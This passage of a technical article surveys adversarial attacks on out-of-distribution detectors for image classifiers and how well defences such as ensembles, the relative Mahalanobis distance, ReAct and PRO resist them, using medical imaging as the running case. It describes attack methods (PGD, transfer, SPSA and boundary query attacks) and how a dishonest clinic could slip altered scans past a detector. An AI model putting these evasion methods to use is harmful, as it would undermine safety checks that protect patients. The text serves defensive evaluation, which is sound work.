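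The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the detector rejects an input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car whose detector rejects an altered stop sign as unfamiliar, so the car fails to stop. A hospital with doctors on duty has a safer fallback.

Researchers can attack the OOD test images, the ID test images or both. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did all three to a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and eight unfamiliar image sets:

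| Images attacked | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| OOD only | 17.2% | 49.5% |
| ID only | 44.8% | 13.6% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance is more robust when the attacker alters unfamiliar images, and softmax confidence is more robust when the attacker alters familiar ones. A paper that tested only one of these attacks could therefore recommend either score, depending on the attack.

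The OOD-only test is closest to the dishonest clinic in the insurance example, which can alter its own unfamiliar scans but not other patients' scans. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also consider one-sided attacks more reasonable in practice. Attacking both sets effectively doubles the budget, since both images in each pair can move towards each other. The two-sided attack is a useful stress test, but its results are not comparable with those of one-sided tests.

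Some defences work mainly against attacks in one direction. PRO, a post-hoc method, adjusts each image to lower the classifier's confidence before scoring it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) combined PRO with GEN, a score based on how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, PRO raised the AUROC from 26.0% to 56.0% against the attack that makes inputs look unfamiliar, but only from 3.5% to 10.5% against the attack that makes them look familiar. PRO would therefore give a hospital little protection against the second attack, which is the one it most needs to guard against.

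Detectors for medical images are also vulnerable. Mirzaei and Mathis tested eight earlier detectors on brain scans from an Alzheimer's study, treating some of the diagnostic classes as unfamiliar. The AUROC fell from between 64.0% and 86.9% on unaltered scans to between 0.0% and 33.9% after an attack on both familiar and unfamiliar scans.

### Why tiny changes are enough

Changing each pixel by one brightness level can reverse the detector's verdict because the attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size hardly changes the score because its effects mostly cancel out.

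A linear score shows the size of this effect. Let $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where the image has $d$ pixel values and each weight $w_i$ is either $w$ or $-w$, with $w > 0$. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Each change adds $\varepsilon w$ to the score, so the total change is $\varepsilon w d$.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is $\varepsilon w \sqrt{d}$. The attack therefore moves the score further than typical noise of the same size by a factor of

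$$\frac{\varepsilon w d}{\varepsilon w \sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.$$

A colour image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 values, so an attack moves the score about 665 times as far as noise typically does. This factor is about 55 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 512 for a grey CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels. If each weight is 0.01 and the budget is 1/255, the attack on the 384-by-384 image moves the score by about 17, while noise typically moves it by about 0.03.

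The attacker gains most when all the weights are equal. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor is about 80% of $\sqrt{d}$. If only one pixel value in a hundred affects the score, the factor is a tenth of $\sqrt{d}$, which is still a large advantage of about 67 for the larger colour image.

Over a small enough change, the gradient gives a good linear approximation of a real, nonlinear detector, and PGD computes a new gradient at every step. The factor grows with the number of pixels, which is one reason to expect lower-resolution images to be harder to attack.

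### Attacks on the wrong target

A detector can appear robust because the attack used to test it was weak, so the first thing to check is the attack's target. Many tests try to change the classifier's label and then measure whether the detector still works. An end-to-end attack targets the detector directly by following the gradient of its OOD score.

A defence called OSAD (Open-Set Adversarial Defence) shows how much this matters. It adds layers to the classifier that remove noise, and trains the network on attacked images from the familiar classes. Its designers tested it with attacks on the label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that test on CIFAR-10 and then attacked the OOD score, using familiar images in both cases:

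| Attack on OSAD | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| On the classifier's label | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| End-to-end, on the OOD score | 77.7% | 54.4% |

Without an attack, the detector's AUROC was 82.7%. The label attack seriously damaged the classifier but lowered the detector's AUROC by only 1.4 points, while the end-to-end attack left the detector only slightly better than guessing. The label attack probably affected the detector so little because it succeeds once the classifier scores a wrong class highest. The classifier may then give that class high confidence, in which case the image still looks in-distribution to the detector.

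Researchers still test detectors with label attacks. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from a trained classifier and has the best reported average AUROC among 15 post-hoc detectors on each of four large networks. Gursoy and Mansard state that their attacks target the classifier and are not adapted to the detector. The detector's task in this test is also different, because it should flag familiar photographs that an attacker has altered to change the label. A good result is useful to a hospital that wants to catch such images, but it does not show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

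Chen and colleagues argue that these images should count as familiar, since a tiny change does not alter what they show. The detectors they tested mostly accepted them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, no detector flagged more than 13% of the altered ones. Softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 flagged only 0.06% of them, compared with 5% of unaltered images, so the attack on the label had made the images look more familiar than unaltered ones.

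Halving the budget to 4/255 weakened the end-to-end attack on familiar images, leaving OSAD with an AUROC of 69.6% instead of 54.4%. The attack also needs enough steps to find the worst change. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough against OSAD, but their own detector's AUROC kept falling until 50. Mirzaei and Mathis used 1,000 steps from 10 random starting points.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

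Even an end-to-end attack can fail to find harmful changes that exist if the gradient no longer points towards them, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a designer multiplies all of a classifier's logits by 1,000. The predicted class stays the same for every image, but a top logit that led by 5 now leads by 5,000, so the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD then has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 1,000.

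*REGroup* (2020), which presents a defence for classifiers, lists three ways a defence can mask gradients: shrinking them almost to zero, removing them altogether or adding noise to them. Any of these can happen by accident, so a designer may believe that a masked model is robust.

According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), many evaluations implicitly assume that the attacker does not know which defence is in use. That assumption is risky for software sold to many hospitals. The remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

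Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that Stanislav Fort co-designed, shows how much the results of a standard test can differ from those of an adaptive one. It protects a classifier, not an OOD detector, but its methods resemble some used to protect detectors. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked it with a budget of 8/255 and strengthened their attack in stages. AutoAttack in the table is a widely used package of four attacks.

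| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, with CrossMax replaced by a plain average while making the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures come from 100 test images and vary by two to four points between runs, far less than the drop from the second row to the last. The attack used only existing techniques. The largest gain came from making the altered images on a simpler version of the model and then testing the real one on them. Those images did more harm than a direct attack. They should have done less if CrossMax had made the model robust, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient.

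Attacks can also be implemented incorrectly. The first version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Fort found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

### Attacks without the model's weights

PGD needs the model's weights, which an outsider may not have. An outsider can instead try a transfer attack, which means training or downloading a similar model, altering an image to fool it, and submitting that image to the real system. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested their own detector this way, using images altered to fool seven other models. When they attacked both familiar and unfamiliar images, the detector's AUROC stayed at 86.5% or higher, compared with 69.3% under a direct attack. Transfer attacks are usually weaker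 than direct ones, so when one does more damage, as with CrossMax, the tester should suspect gradient masking.

The other alternative is a query attack, in which the attacker submits slightly different versions of an image and learns from the answers which changes help. If the system displays its OOD score, the attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but a 384-by-384 colour image would need more than 442,000 queries for a single step. A method called SPSA needs fewer queries. It adds a random pattern to the whole image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the scores of the two results. The difference gives a rough estimate of the slope in that direction, and averaging over many patterns improves the estimate.

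A system that shows only whether it flagged the image gives an attacker less information, but still enough for some attacks. The boundary attack starts from an image that the system already accepts and gradually moves it towards the image the attacker wants to submit, keeping each change only if the system still accepts the image. A dishonest clinic could do this with its own copy of the software. Limiting the number of submissions would slow the attack, and a log of many near-identical scans would be suspicious.

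Query attacks also test a defence's claims, because they work without gradients. The REGroup paper uses SPSA and the boundary attack for this purpose. If a query attack succeeds where PGD fails, the defence has probably masked its gradients.

### Errors at a fixed threshold

AUROC under attack measures how well the scores still rank the images, but a hospital uses a fixed threshold set in advance. The ten inputs from the first section show how AUROC can differ from the results at a fixed threshold. The ID scores were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the OOD scores were 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The threshold was 7, which accepted all the ID inputs. Suppose an attacker can move any score by 2.4.

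| Inputs attacked | AUROC | FPR95, threshold set again after the attack | OOD accepted, threshold kept at 7 | ID flagged, threshold kept at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| OOD only | 72% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| ID only | 72% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 48% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The one-sided attacks have the same AUROC and FPR95, but they affect patients differently. Altering only OOD inputs makes the system miss four out of five unfamiliar cases instead of two. Altering only ID inputs causes one false alarm and no additional misses. FPR95 does not show this difference because it is usually computed by resetting the threshold to accept 95% of the attacked ID inputs, which a hospital would not do.

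When only OOD images change, the threshold stays where the hospital set it, and FPR95 is the attacker's success rate. When Stoica and colleagues tested the attack that makes images look familiar on CIFAR-10, it reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence to 57.8% at a budget of 2/255. That is still better than guessing, but the FPR95 was 92.6%, so the detector would have let through more than nine in ten unfamiliar images.

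The gap can be even wider when researchers attack both sets. For a detector trained on German traffic signs, Chen and colleagues report that an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence from 98.5% to 73.3% and raised FPR95 from 1.1% to 97.6%. The attack made the detector almost useless for a system that must accept nearly all familiar images, although the AUROC alone suggests that it was weakened but still somewhat useful.

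A test for a hospital should therefore set the threshold on unaltered familiar scans and report both the share of attacked unfamiliar scans that the system accepts and the share of attacked familiar scans that it flags.

### Ordinary noise

The $\sqrt{d}$ calculation, which suggests that random noise is fairly harmless, applies only to noise as small as the attacker's changes. Mirzaei and Mathis added Gaussian noise, the grain that a sensor produces in poor light, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. The noise came from a standard benchmark of image corruptions, which does not keep it as small as an attacker's changes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the eight earlier detectors had an AUROC of 75.6% to 100% on clean images and only 54.5% to 60.4% on noisy ones. The AUROC of Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector fell much less, from 88.2% to 84.3%.

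Noise reduced the eight detectors' AUROC to near chance, while PGD with a budget of 8/255 pushed it well below chance, to between 0.8% and 37.8%.

The size of the noise effect is uncertain. A second table in the same paper lists one of the detectors at 62.4% under Gaussian noise instead of 60.4%. Shot noise, another kind of grain, did much less harm, and seven of the eight detectors kept an AUROC of 67.5% to 80.9%. The eight detectors averaged between 68.1% and 74.9% over 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Those averages are probably a better guide to everyday conditions than the Gaussian figures alone, although a new scanner could produce the noise that a particular detector handles worst. A hospital can check this without knowing how to carry out an attack, by adding realistic noise to its own scans and counting the errors at its usual threshold.

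## What ensembles and the relative Mahalanobis distance achieve

Fort tested two ways to make a detector more robust to attack without changing the classifier. One replaces the usual score with the relative Mahalanobis distance, and the other averages the scores of several detectors. Each reduced the effect of the attack, and combining them reduced it further, but altered images were still much more likely than unaltered ones to be mistaken for in-distribution images.

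### The size of the damage

Fort attacked the large vision transformer described earlier, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. The transformer takes 384-by-384-pixel images, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 originals before altering them. Fort tried to make 128 CIFAR-10 images look familiar by taking 30 steps along the signs of the gradient, and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged. Interpolating between steps then gave each image's score when its most changed pixel had moved by 1/255.

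| Score | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack of 1/255 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | under 10% | over 84 |
| Softmax confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% | 66.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% | 56.65 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% | 25.27 |

Only the relative Mahalanobis distance stayed above 50%. With 128 altered images, each figure could be off by a few points, but the gaps between the rows are much larger.

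The human benchmark of about 96% on this task comes from a single person. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), an earlier paper by Fort and two colleagues, reports that one of its authors sorted between 940 and 1,700 images in each of three sessions and scored between 95.67% and 96.14%. Nobody repeated the test with altered images, but a change of one brightness level is practically invisible, so that person would presumably have scored about the same. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better than the person on ordinary images but worse than chance on altered ones.

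### Subtracting the background

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) introduced the relative distance in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They wanted better detection on ordinary images and did not have attacks in mind. The score needs one extra mean and one extra covariance matrix. Let $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the mean and covariance of all the training features together, ignoring the class labels. Then

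$$S_{\text{relative}}(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

The first term is the plain Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, and the second is the distance to the training data as a whole, which Ren and colleagues call the background. Apart from constants, the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the features fit a single bell curve estimated from all the training data than they fit the bell curve of the nearest class.

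The two-dimensional example from the first section shows what the subtraction does. Class A has its mean at (2, 2), class B has its mean at (8, 2), and within each class the variances are 4 and 0.25. If the classes are equally large, the training data as a whole has its mean at (5, 2). Its variance is 4 + 9 = 13 along the first feature, because the class means are spread out, and still 0.25 along the second.

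| Input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (2, 3.5) | 9 | 9.69 | −0.69 |
| (2, 2), the centre of A | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

Suppose an attacker tries to make the input at (2, 3.5) pass as familiar by lowering its second feature from 3.5 to 2. The plain distance falls from 9 to 0, but the relative distance stays at −0.69, so the attacker gains nothing under the relative score. The classes do not differ along the second feature, so both terms of the relative distance fall by the same amount and the subtraction cancels the change.

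But the relative distance resists attack along that direction only because it ignores the direction entirely. Even without an attack, it gives this input the same score as the centre of class A, whereas the plain distance would have flagged the input for a doctor to review.

Ren and colleagues found the same structure in a real network trained on CIFAR-100. They split its features into independent directions and measured how much each contributed to the score. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images lay clearly further out than CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions the two sets looked alike, but these directions made up a large part of the score and obscured the difference. Subtracting the background reduced their contribution almost to zero and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

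An attacker can also lower the plain distance along those shared directions, by moving the features of an unfamiliar image closer to the training data in general without moving them closer to any particular class. The relative distance mostly cancels that movement, so the attacker has to make the image resemble one class more than it resembles the training data as a whole, which is probably harder within the same budget.

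Fort did not test this explanation and notes only that the result agrees with earlier work in which the relative distance was stable. On a genomics task, Ren and colleagues had found that the plain distance got worse late in training while the relative distance levelled off. In Fort's results, a typical CIFAR-10 image scores about 2,800 on the plain distance and about 300 on the relative one, so the background accounts for almost nine-tenths of the plain score, which fits the explanation. A direct test would record the directions in which an attack on the plain distance moves an image's features.

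There is also some evidence against this account, because on ordinary images the relative distance helps much less once a transformer has been fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning a smaller vision transformer, Ren and colleagues measured 67.19% with the plain distance and 79.91% with the relative one. After fine-tuning, they measured 94.42% and 93.09%. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions. If so, Fort's fine-tuned transformer should have had few left for an attacker to use. Both accounts could be right if the shared directions no longer confuse the detector on ordinary images but an attacker can still push features along them.

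### Averaging two detectors

Fort built the ensemble by adding a second network, a hybrid that runs a ResNet-50 before the transformer, and averaging the two networks' OOD scores. Both networks took 224 by 224 pixel images. The attack targeted the ensemble end to end by following the gradient of the averaged score.

| Score and condition | Transformer | Hybrid | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance, no attack | 97.72% | 96.95% | 97.91% |
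| Plain distance, attack of 1/255 | 56.14% | 54.94% | 68.67% |
| Relative distance, no attack | 96.92% | 97.09% | 97.69% |
| Relative distance, attack of 1/255 | 69.82% | 68.53% | 78.64% |

Under attack, the ensemble scored 12.5 points higher than its better member with the plain Mahalanobis distance and 8.8 points higher with the relative one. The best combination still fell from an AUROC of 97.69% to 78.64%. Fort's paper prints this loss as 9.05 points, but the difference is 19.05, so the printed figure seems to be missing a digit. The attack raised the chance that an unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than a random familiar one from about 2% to 21%.

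The gradient of an average explains both the gain and its limits. For $N$ detectors with scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$,

$$\nabla S_{\text{ensemble}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S_i(x).$$

If an attacker can change each pixel by up to a small amount ε, they can move a detector's score by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. Suppose an image has three pixels, and two detectors have gradients (3, −2, 1) and (2, 1, −2). The attacker can move the first detector's score by 6ε and the second's by 5ε. An ensemble that averages the two scores has gradient (2.5, −0.5, −0.5), so the attacker can move its score by only 3.5ε. The ensemble's score moves less because the two gradients have opposite signs on the second and third pixels and mostly cancel there.

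An attack can shift an ensemble's average score by at most the mean of the shifts it could cause by attacking each member separately. If the members' gradients agree in sign at every pixel, the shift reaches this limit and a second detector adds no protection. If the gradients are about equally large but unrelated, averaging reduces the shift by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ detectors. With two detectors, the attacker then needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as large for the same effect. A hospital would need 64 detectors to withstand a perturbation of 8/255 as well as one detector withstands 1/255.

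Averaging also shrinks the effect of random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so a deliberate change keeps its advantage over noise of the same size. The figure of 64 is optimistic, because networks trained on the same images for the same task learn similar features and have related gradients.

### Earlier attempts to combine defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) measured how much that similarity helps an attacker in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They combined three detectors of altered images, each from a different research group, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Fooling the CIFAR-10 classifier alone required a change of length 0.11 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), while fooling the classifier and all three detectors required 0.18. Spread evenly over the image, that is an increase from about 0.5 to about 0.8 brightness levels per pixel value.

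He and colleagues then made images to fool one detector and tried them on the others. Images made against the second detector fooled the third 92% of the time and the first 51% of the time. The third was the weak one, and images made against it fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, so adding it to either helped very little. A combination can even be easier to beat than one of its parts. On CIFAR-10, images had to be changed by an average of 0.945 to beat a filter that reduces the number of colours, but by only 0.601 to beat a detector that combined it with a smoothing filter.

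These systems tested for tampering, while Fort's tested for unfamiliar content. Unlike Fort's, they required an image to pass every detector, so a good score from one could not make up for a bad score from another. In both cases, though, the attacker has to find a single change that works on all the members.

A plain average has another weakness, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. An attacker can concentrate on one member and push its output far enough to dominate the average. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, this makes a familiar scan look unfamiliar more easily than the reverse. Suppose two detectors both give a familiar scan a typical score of 1,000. Raising one score to 4,600 brings the average to 2,800, which is typical of an unfamiliar scan. If both detectors instead give an unfamiliar scan 2,800, reducing one score to zero, the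 lowest possible distance, still leaves an average of 1,400. Averaging this score therefore protects somewhat better against making an unfamiliar scan look familiar, which is the attack a hospital fears most. The relative distance and the energy score can go below zero, so they have no such limit.

Adding members does not protect an ensemble against larger perturbations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked their combined prediction. The ensemble was more accurate than its members at every perturbation size they tried, but at 8/255 its accuracy was about 0%. This led them to the CrossMax rule. At 4/255, the ten networks' combined accuracy was 22% with CrossMax and 4% without its two normalising steps.

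The larger defence built around CrossMax mostly failed when Zhang and colleagues attacked it, as the previous section described. They also checked the original attack with a test that any designer could run, rebuilding the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a harmful change nearby. The original attack found such a change for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness. A plain average is at least easier to test reliably, because it does not hide the gradient.

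### Smaller images

The largest improvement in Fort's paper came from limiting how many values the attacker could change. In the main experiment, the attacker could change each of the 442,368 values of the enlarged image separately. In another test, Fort let the attacker change only the 3,072 values of the original 32-by-32 image and enlarged it afterwards. With the same budget of 1/255, the AUROC rose from 41.33% to 93.11% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 71.84% to 90.13% for the relative distance.

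The $\sqrt{d}$ calculation predicts such a difference, since the attacker's advantage over noise is 12 times smaller for the small image. The relative distance is also no longer ahead. But Fort used just 32 altered images here, so a gap of three points means little when one image accounts for 3% of the result.

A defender can use this effect only if the system shrinks the image after the attacker has altered it. Ordinary shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. An attacker can still shift the average by ε by raising every pixel in a block by ε, but any finer pattern disappears, so the attack on the large image is no stronger than an attack on the small one. This protection fails if the attacker can submit an image at the network's full input size.

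The other condition is that the smaller image still shows what the doctor needs. The CIFAR images lost nothing in Fort's test because they were already 32 by 32. If a hospital shrank a 512-by-512 CT slice to that size, each pixel would average 256 of the original pixels, and a nodule originally six pixels across would fill about a tenth of one pixel. Halving the width and height is more realistic, but it only halves the attacker's advantage over noise.

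Small images alone do not make a detector safe, either. Chen and colleagues defeated CIFAR-10 detectors, which use 32-by-32 images, with perturbations of 1/255, though they altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. Fort's 93.11% may be due as much to the large transformer as to the small image size.

### Detectors that use captions

The worst result in Fort's first table belongs to CLIP, which compares images with captions. The detector had two word lists, the names of the CIFAR-100 classes and those of the CIFAR-10 classes. With higher scores meaning less familiar, its score was

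$$S_{\text{CLIP}}(x) = \max_j \operatorname{sim}(x, \text{unfamiliar name}_j) - \max_i \operatorname{sim}(x, \text{familiar name}_i),$$

where sim is the similarity between image and caption. The second list gave the detector an advantage that a hospital could not have, because it named the very classes that were supposed to be unknown. Even so, the AUROC fell below 10% at 1/255. Fort does not explain why CLIP did so much worse than the rest. One possible reason is that the attacker only has to bring the image close to any one of a hundred familiar captions, and moving away from the unfamiliar ones lowers the score as well.

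Attackers don't need much of the information Fort used. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) made familiar images look unfamiliar to a CLIP detector by pushing their features as far as possible from where they started, which requires neither the class names nor any training data. On unaltered images the detector had an AUROC above 95% and an FPR95 below 10%. After the attack, it flagged nearly all the familiar images as unfamiliar. They also turned random noise into images that the detector almost always accepted as familiar, which required the name of one familiar class. Disguising a real scan is a different task from starting with noise, and they leave natural starting images to later work.

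The attacks also carried over between models, for example from CLIP to DINOv2, a vision model that does not use captions. An attacker may therefore not need access to a hospital's own model. A few public models account for most downloads, and if a company builds its detector on one of them without retraining it, most of the detector's weights are already public.

Tests with ordinary noise would not reveal the problem. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that CLIP-type detectors tolerate common image noise well, but that small changes to caption wording disrupt them.

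Researchers can harden CLIP, but the evidence so far covers only attacks on its class labels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) still describes the standard model as highly vulnerable to an attacker who knows its weights. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) presents a hardening method called R-Adapt and tests it on 16 datasets. Under PGD at 1/255, its strongest version was 6.8 points more accurate than FARE, an earlier hardened model. In one comparison, R-Adapt also classified 64% to 67% of unaltered images correctly, while other hardened models classified 49% to 56% correctly. A model that resists changes to its labels may still fail, as OSAD did, when the attack targets the OOD score, so researchers would have to attack a detector built on these models to learn whether it is robust.

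CLIP can also be part of an ensemble. COOkeD, a detector (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025), averages the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier, CLIP given the class names, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features. It improves detection on unaltered images and copes well with mislabelled training data and changes of style. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call this robustness, but they did not test attacks. Two of the three members share CLIP's image encoder, so an attacker who fools the encoder will probably change the outputs of both.

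### Harder tests

Fort's attack was weak, even for its small budget. A pixel that moved in the same direction at every step reached 1/255 after about 13 of the 30 steps, and because the attack had no projection, the later steps do not count towards the results at 1/255. PGD would have held that pixel at its limit and kept improving the others. The true AUROCs at 1/255 are therefore probably lower than the published ones, for both the repaired detectors and the others.

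The benefit of the relative distance also depends on what the unfamiliar images show. When Fort replaced CIFAR-10 with the house numbers of SVHN, the attack reduced detection with the plain distance from 99.40% to 34.47%, and with the relative distance from 97.19% to 43.22%. The relative distance's lead under attack was 9 points, down from 30 with CIFAR-10, and both scores were worse than guessing. House numbers are far OOD, but in this test they were easier to disguise than CIFAR-10 images. Fort treats this as weak evidence that far OOD is more vulnerable in general, which is reasonable for one pair of image sets. A hospital should at least not assume that an attacker can't disguise a chest X-ray sent to its skin classifier just because the X-ray looks so different from a skin image.

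Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the relative distance on vision transformers at 8/255, averaging over eight unfamiliar image sets:

| Images attacked | Relative distance, CIFAR-10 | Plain distance, CIFAR-100 | Relative distance, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| OOD only | 44.6% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| ID only | 42.7% | 5.3% | 36.5% |
| Both | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the relative distance was less robust than the plain distance to the more dangerous attack, which alters only the OOD images. The plain distance had scored 49.5% there. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the relative distance was 8 points better. It was also consistently better when the attacker altered familiar images, a case that Fort did not measure in bulk. All the attacked results are below 50% and come from only 10 attack steps, so a longer attack might have lowered them further.

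Nobody has tested Fort's two-network ensemble at this budget of 8/255. The $\sqrt{N}$ estimate suggests that it would do about as well as a single network attacked at 5.7/255, so it is unlikely to withstand the attack.

### When the cheap fixes are worth having

Fort recommends both fixes where possible, as an easy measure that takes few resources, but expects safety-critical systems to need stronger defences. The harder tests support that expectation. A budget of 1/255 is the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and an attacker who can alter a scan at all can usually alter it by more.

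The first half is better supported for the ensemble. In both of Fort's comparisons, averaging raised the AUROC on unaltered images above that of the better member, by 0.2 and 0.6 points. In the skin study, averaging five networks raised it by 2.2 points. To get this improvement, the hospital has to train and run every additional network. An ensemble can still be a poor detector, as it was on the lung scans, but it seldom does worse than a typical member.

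The relative distance takes almost no computation, but it can make detection worse when there is no attack. It performed slightly worse than the plain distance on Fort's transformer and much worse in the medical tests of Gutbrod and colleagues. In those tests, its AUROC without any attack was lower than the 71.84% it reached under attack in Fort's experiment. A hospital with similar data would miss more unfamiliar cases in daily use in return for some protection against an attack that may never happen.

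The hospital also can't rely on results from another network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports that the plain distance works very well on some modern vision models and poorly on others that seem similar. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this difference to feature vectors whose lengths vary too much for the bell curves to fit. Scaling every vector to the same length improved Mahalanobis-based detection consistently across 44 models, and it takes as little computation as subtracting the background. That work focused on ordinary images, so the hospital would also need to measure how the scaling affects attacks before relying on it.

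## Other repairs that leave the trained model unchanged

Other post-hoc methods keep the trained classifier but cap or rescale its activations, alter the image before scoring it, or score many noisy copies of the image and take the median. A different approach is to look for the attacker's change and reject any image that seems altered.

### Clipping and reshaping activations

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. An unfamiliar image sometimes produces a few very large ones, which can make the logits large enough for the image to look familiar. ReAct replaces every activation above a limit with the limit itself. Suppose a logit is the sum of four activations. A familiar image has activations of 2, 3, 2 and 3, which total 10. An unfamiliar one has 0, 0, 1 and 11, which total 12. With a limit of 4, the familiar image still totals 10, but the unfamiliar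 one drops to 5.

ASH (activation shaping) sets the weaker activations to zero and rescales the rest. A later method, SCALE, only rescales.

How well these methods work depends heavily on the network. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that these methods beat all other types of post-hoc detector on ImageNet but did badly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, ASH averaged an AUROC of 77.42% over six unfamiliar image sets, compared with 89.83% for plain softmax confidence. ReAct's lead on ImageNet also disappeared when Krumpl and colleagues switched to a modern training recipe.

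Limiting each activation does not stop an attacker, because activations within the limit can still add up to a large logit. If the attacker changes the unfamiliar image so that its activations become 3, 3, 3 and 4, the logit is 13 and ReAct clips nothing. Clipping can also mask the gradient, because the gradient through a clipped activation is zero, so a tester should remove the limit while making the altered images.

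### Nudging the image before scoring

ODIN changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, divides the logits by a temperature and then computes the confidence. Its designers expected this change to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. That works for some far-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ODIN had the best AUROC, 95.24%, of all the detectors that Chen, Yeh and colleagues tried on handwritten digits. On the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100, it reached only 82.18%, five points below plain softmax confidence. The researchers explain that familiar images already have high confidence and cannot gain much more, while near-OOD images can.

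Their own method, PRO, nudges the image the other way. Let $q(x)$ be the confidence. Starting from the original image $x_0$, PRO takes $K$ small steps that lower it,

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x q(x_{t-1})),$$

and keeps the lowest confidence it finds, $\min\{q(x_0), \dots, q(x_K)\}$. These are the steps of a PGD attack without the projection, with $\eta$ as the step size. PRO keeps the minimum because a step can overshoot and raise the confidence by accident.

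The method relies on confidence falling further for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Chen, Yeh and colleagues prove a limit on the average fall for familiar images. If the classifier's worst-case training loss on these images averages less than $L$, and its top class is the correct one, then the lowest confidence it can be pushed to averages more than $e^{-L}$, which is about 82% for $L = 0.2$. The proof does not show that confidence falls for unfamiliar images, so only experiments support that part.

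On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PRO lowered the average FPR95 of the GEN score from 41.04% to 29.60%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images did slightly better, at 27.52%. PRO was far ahead on a network built to withstand common corruptions, where it lowered the FPR95 from 42.85% to 19.82%. Its advantage shrank on ImageNet. When a network has more classes, the same small perturbation reduces its confidence on familiar images more, so they are harder to tell apart from unfamiliar ones.

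### Protection in one direction

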